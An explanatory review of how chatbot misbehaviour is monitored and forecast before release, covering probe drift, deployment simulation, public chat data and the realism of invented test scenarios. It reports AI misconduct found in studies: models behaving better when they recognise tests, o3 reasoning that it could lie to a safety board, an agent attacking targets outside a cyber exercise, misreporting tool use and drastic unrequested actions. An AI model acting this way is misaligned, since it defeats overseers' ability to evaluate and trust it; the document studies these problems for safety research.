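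An update to the chatbot can also make a probe less accurate, even if the traffic stays the same, because it changes the activations the probe reads. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, changed the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) by a median of only −0.002. However, AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can stay almost the same while a probe with a fixed threshold raises many more false alarms. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept the prompts, probes and thresholds fixed across 16 updates to public models. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their main tests.

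This can happen when an update raises every score by a similar amount. The ranking stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the old threshold. If harmless scores follow a normal curve, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations increases a 1% false-alarm rate to 15%. Shire and Kim restored the original rate without new labels by scoring stored harmless prompts with the updated model and resetting the threshold. They cite a similar study in which this worked only when the harmless prompts came from the same population as those used to validate the original threshold.

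## Predicting a chatbot's behaviour before release

A monitor works only once a chatbot is in use, but developers also want to know before release how often a new model will misbehave. Most safety tests can't be used to predict this because they consist of handwritten scenarios or prompts chosen for their difficulty.

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test uses real requests that earlier models answered badly. GPT-5.4 broke OpenAI's rules on 6.7% of the test's prompts about sexual content. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate in ordinary use at about 0.11% of replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic.

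A difficult test could still be useful if its scores rose and fell with the failure rate in use, but they may not, because prompts on which old models failed may not include those on which only a new model fails. None of the four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 failed any extremism prompt in the test, yet in use GPT-5.4 produced extremist content more than five times as often as GPT-5.2 (4.6 against 0.8 per 100,000 replies). One kind of prompt can also distort the score. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, and OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

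### When a model recognises a test

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the records from each conventional test they tried, including SWE-bench. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

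Suppose a model invents facts in 2% of ordinary conversations but in only 0.2% of conversations it classifies as tests. If it classifies every conversation in an evaluation as a test, the evaluation will measure a rate of about 0.2%. Adding more prompts of the same kind will make that estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 2%.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines the written reasoning of the model o3 for signs that it considers whether it is being tested. In one exercise, the model answers a private survey and must then send a copy to a safety board, which may deny it upgrades if its answers seem power-seeking. In one run, it reasoned that it could lie because the board had no way to check, but then that a hidden evaluation might compare the two versions. During one stage of training that included no safety exercises, the share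 of safety-test runs in which the model explicitly reasoned about being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulated network. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. The model often considered that the network might be simulated. The institute could not tell whether it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the network was simulated, in which case the test overstates the danger.

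### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, avoid invented prompts altogether. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
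4. Have another model grade every reply for each known kind, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. Software first removed identifying details. The study excluded business customers, people who had not agreed to let their data be used to improve models, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

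They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including banned content, such as harassment, and forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The table gives some of the forecast rates for GPT-5.4 per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
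| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across the whole series. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which means using the web browser to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

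### How good the forecasts were

A developer may care most about whether a problem will get better or worse. In 13 cases, a kind of banned content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks, with nine of the ten remaining cases predicted correctly against seven for Challenging Prompts. Nine of the original 13 cases come from simulations of models that OpenAI had already released.

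Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the results. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model came out, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes.

 

The simulation beat Challenging Prompts on six of the nine kinds of banned content that both covered. The average advantage was statistically significant in the final analysis (p = 0.047) but not in the original March forecasts (p = 0.13), and the team corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results.

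Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour no better than assuming it would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures. The simulation scored better than that assumption on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but slightly worse on average. Its biggest shortfall was on fabricated facts, and without that category its average score would have been the better of the two.

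In the 11 cases where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation did better than a forecast of no change in eight. This comparison favours the simulation because a forecast of no change must be off by at least that factor in all 11 cases. A developer also can't know in advance which cases will change that much.

Automated search of simulated replies for new misbehaviour has had only one real trial, on calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers ran the search after release, but it would have found the behaviour beforehand. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so the search might still miss rarer faults.

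### Old conversations and an unfaithful environment

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. The total error is then a product:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / real rate)

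The forecast's total error is the effect of using old conversations multiplied by the effect of the simulated environment. Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, and the simulation gives 10 on new conversations and 8 on old ones. The environment makes the forecast four times too low, and the old conversations lower it by a further factor of 1.25, so it ends up five times too low. If the simulation had given 20 on old conversations, the two errors would have partly cancelled, and the forecast would have been two times too low.

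Most of the error in the worst forecasts came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed. Calculator hacking may be especially sensitive to such differences because it depends on how the model uses its browser.

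The age of the conversations mattered less, perhaps because the models were similar and only months apart. A bigger change between models could make old conversations much less useful. If the current model can't edit spreadsheets, few people will ask it to. Reweighting the recordings can't add the missing requests, so they will contain little evidence of how a new model that can edit spreadsheets will behave.

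In recorded conversations, users wrote their later messages in response to the earlier model's replies. The simulation replaces only the next reply, so it doesn't show how a user would react to the new model over several turns. Simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in early trials.

OpenAI now publishes forecasts of this kind. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. It also predicted 40% more banned sexual content than from the old model, based on comparing simulations of the two so that errors common to both would cancel. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had since changed too much.

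### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's behaviour depends on files, websites and other systems that change after the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff worked with the company's coding agent, Codex.

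The researchers gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then had to pick the real continuation from a pair of one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, when random guessing would give 50%. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, so another judge might detect differences that this one missed.

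OpenAI used a similar simulation for GPT-6 Astra, on 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge picked the simulated session 42.6% of the time, but Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs. The rate was 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. On tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, though a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

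### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5-series models to forecast how the models would behave after release. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic.

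An outsider could therefore learn roughly which failures are common and which are rare. Detecting a change between two models is harder, because 22 of the 27 changes in banned content the study lists were smaller than a factor of 2.44. But errors that affect both models alike can cancel out, and comparisons using WildChat were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

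Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat was least accurate at predicting misbehaviour linked to tools and long tasks, with errors about 37 times those for other kinds. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all eight kinds of misalignment, six of which belong to that group. A few extreme values may explain the discrepancy. It is plausible that WildChat does worse on this group, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

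Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in forecasts of misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but it made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model invents a risky scenario and plays the user and the tools for the model under test. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these 11 models. This may mean that ordinary chats contain some information about dangerous behaviour, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. An OpenAI model judged the WildChat responses and may have favoured OpenAI's own models.

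The accuracy figures come from comparisons with private traffic. A researcher who uses WildChat to test another company's model can't assume the same accuracy unless that company makes the same comparison with its own traffic.

### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in ten million conversations. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in a million simulated conversations is

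1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

If a chatbot fails in one of every 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. A product with 100 million conversations a week would still have about ten such failures every week. Developers would need to simulate about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing one. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages.

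Developers can find rare failures with fewer tests if they know which kind of conversation to test. Suppose all the failures occur in one kind that makes up 0.1% of traffic, and one in 10,000 conversations of that kind fails. Testing 30,000 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Multiplying the measured rate by 0.001 gives the rate for all traffic. This method fails if the danger comes from a new ability that no recorded conversation uses, so developers still need invented scenarios for rare and severe risks.

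### Making invented scenarios more realistic

A model may recognise an invented scenario from its task or from its surroundings, such as an implausible tool response. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these two cues in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested whether models would sabotage safety research at an AI company, using a modified version of Petri that imitates Claude Code.

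To isolate the effect of the surroundings, the researchers took real Claude Code sessions from the institute's staff, summarised the tasks, and had the simulator re-create them. They then showed models a real and a simulated session and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. The same models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real work, often because the stakes were unusually high.

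Souly and colleagues argue that when a task makes a model suspect it is being tested, the suspicion may be unavoidable but needn't invalidate the test. If a real request of the same kind would make the model equally suspicious, it may behave the same way in both cases. This holds only to the extent that the test tasks match those in deployment. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but a model that sabotaged research only when confident it wouldn't be caught could have passed.

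In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to remove more of the clues. In critique refinement, Petri's simulator drafts each message or tool response, a copy of the model under test criticises whatever looks artificial, and the simulator revises the draft. The copy then picks the most realistic version. The table shows how often models judged a simulated session more realistic than a real conversation from WildChat.

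| Model under test | Ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Their other technique, DISH, runs the model inside real coding-agent software instead of an imitation. On coding scenarios, DISH raised GPT-5.5's figure from 0.1% to 3%, and adding critique refinement raised it to 9%.

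Risky scenarios involve different tasks from everyday chats, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the task from that of its surroundings. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also re-created 50 real coding sessions from their opening messages. Even with the better of the two techniques, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 picked the simulated session as more realistic less than 20% of the time, so the surroundings evidently still made it recognisable. With older models, Souly and colleagues had found that simulated and real sessions were picked almost equally often.

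More realistic scenarios also changed what the tests found. Worrying behaviour fell in GPT-5.5, partly because the crude versions had provoked it into drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. It rose in Sonnet 4.6, which tended to refuse openly harmful requests but went along with harm hidden in routine work. Crude scenarios could therefore mislead a developer about how safe each model is and which one is safer.

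Revising the scenarios for realism sometimes moved them away from the danger they were meant to test. For GPT-5.5, a score for keeping to the intended scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Critique refinement also gives a copy of the model under test some influence over how the model is tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that any model exploited this, though they did not test for it specifically.
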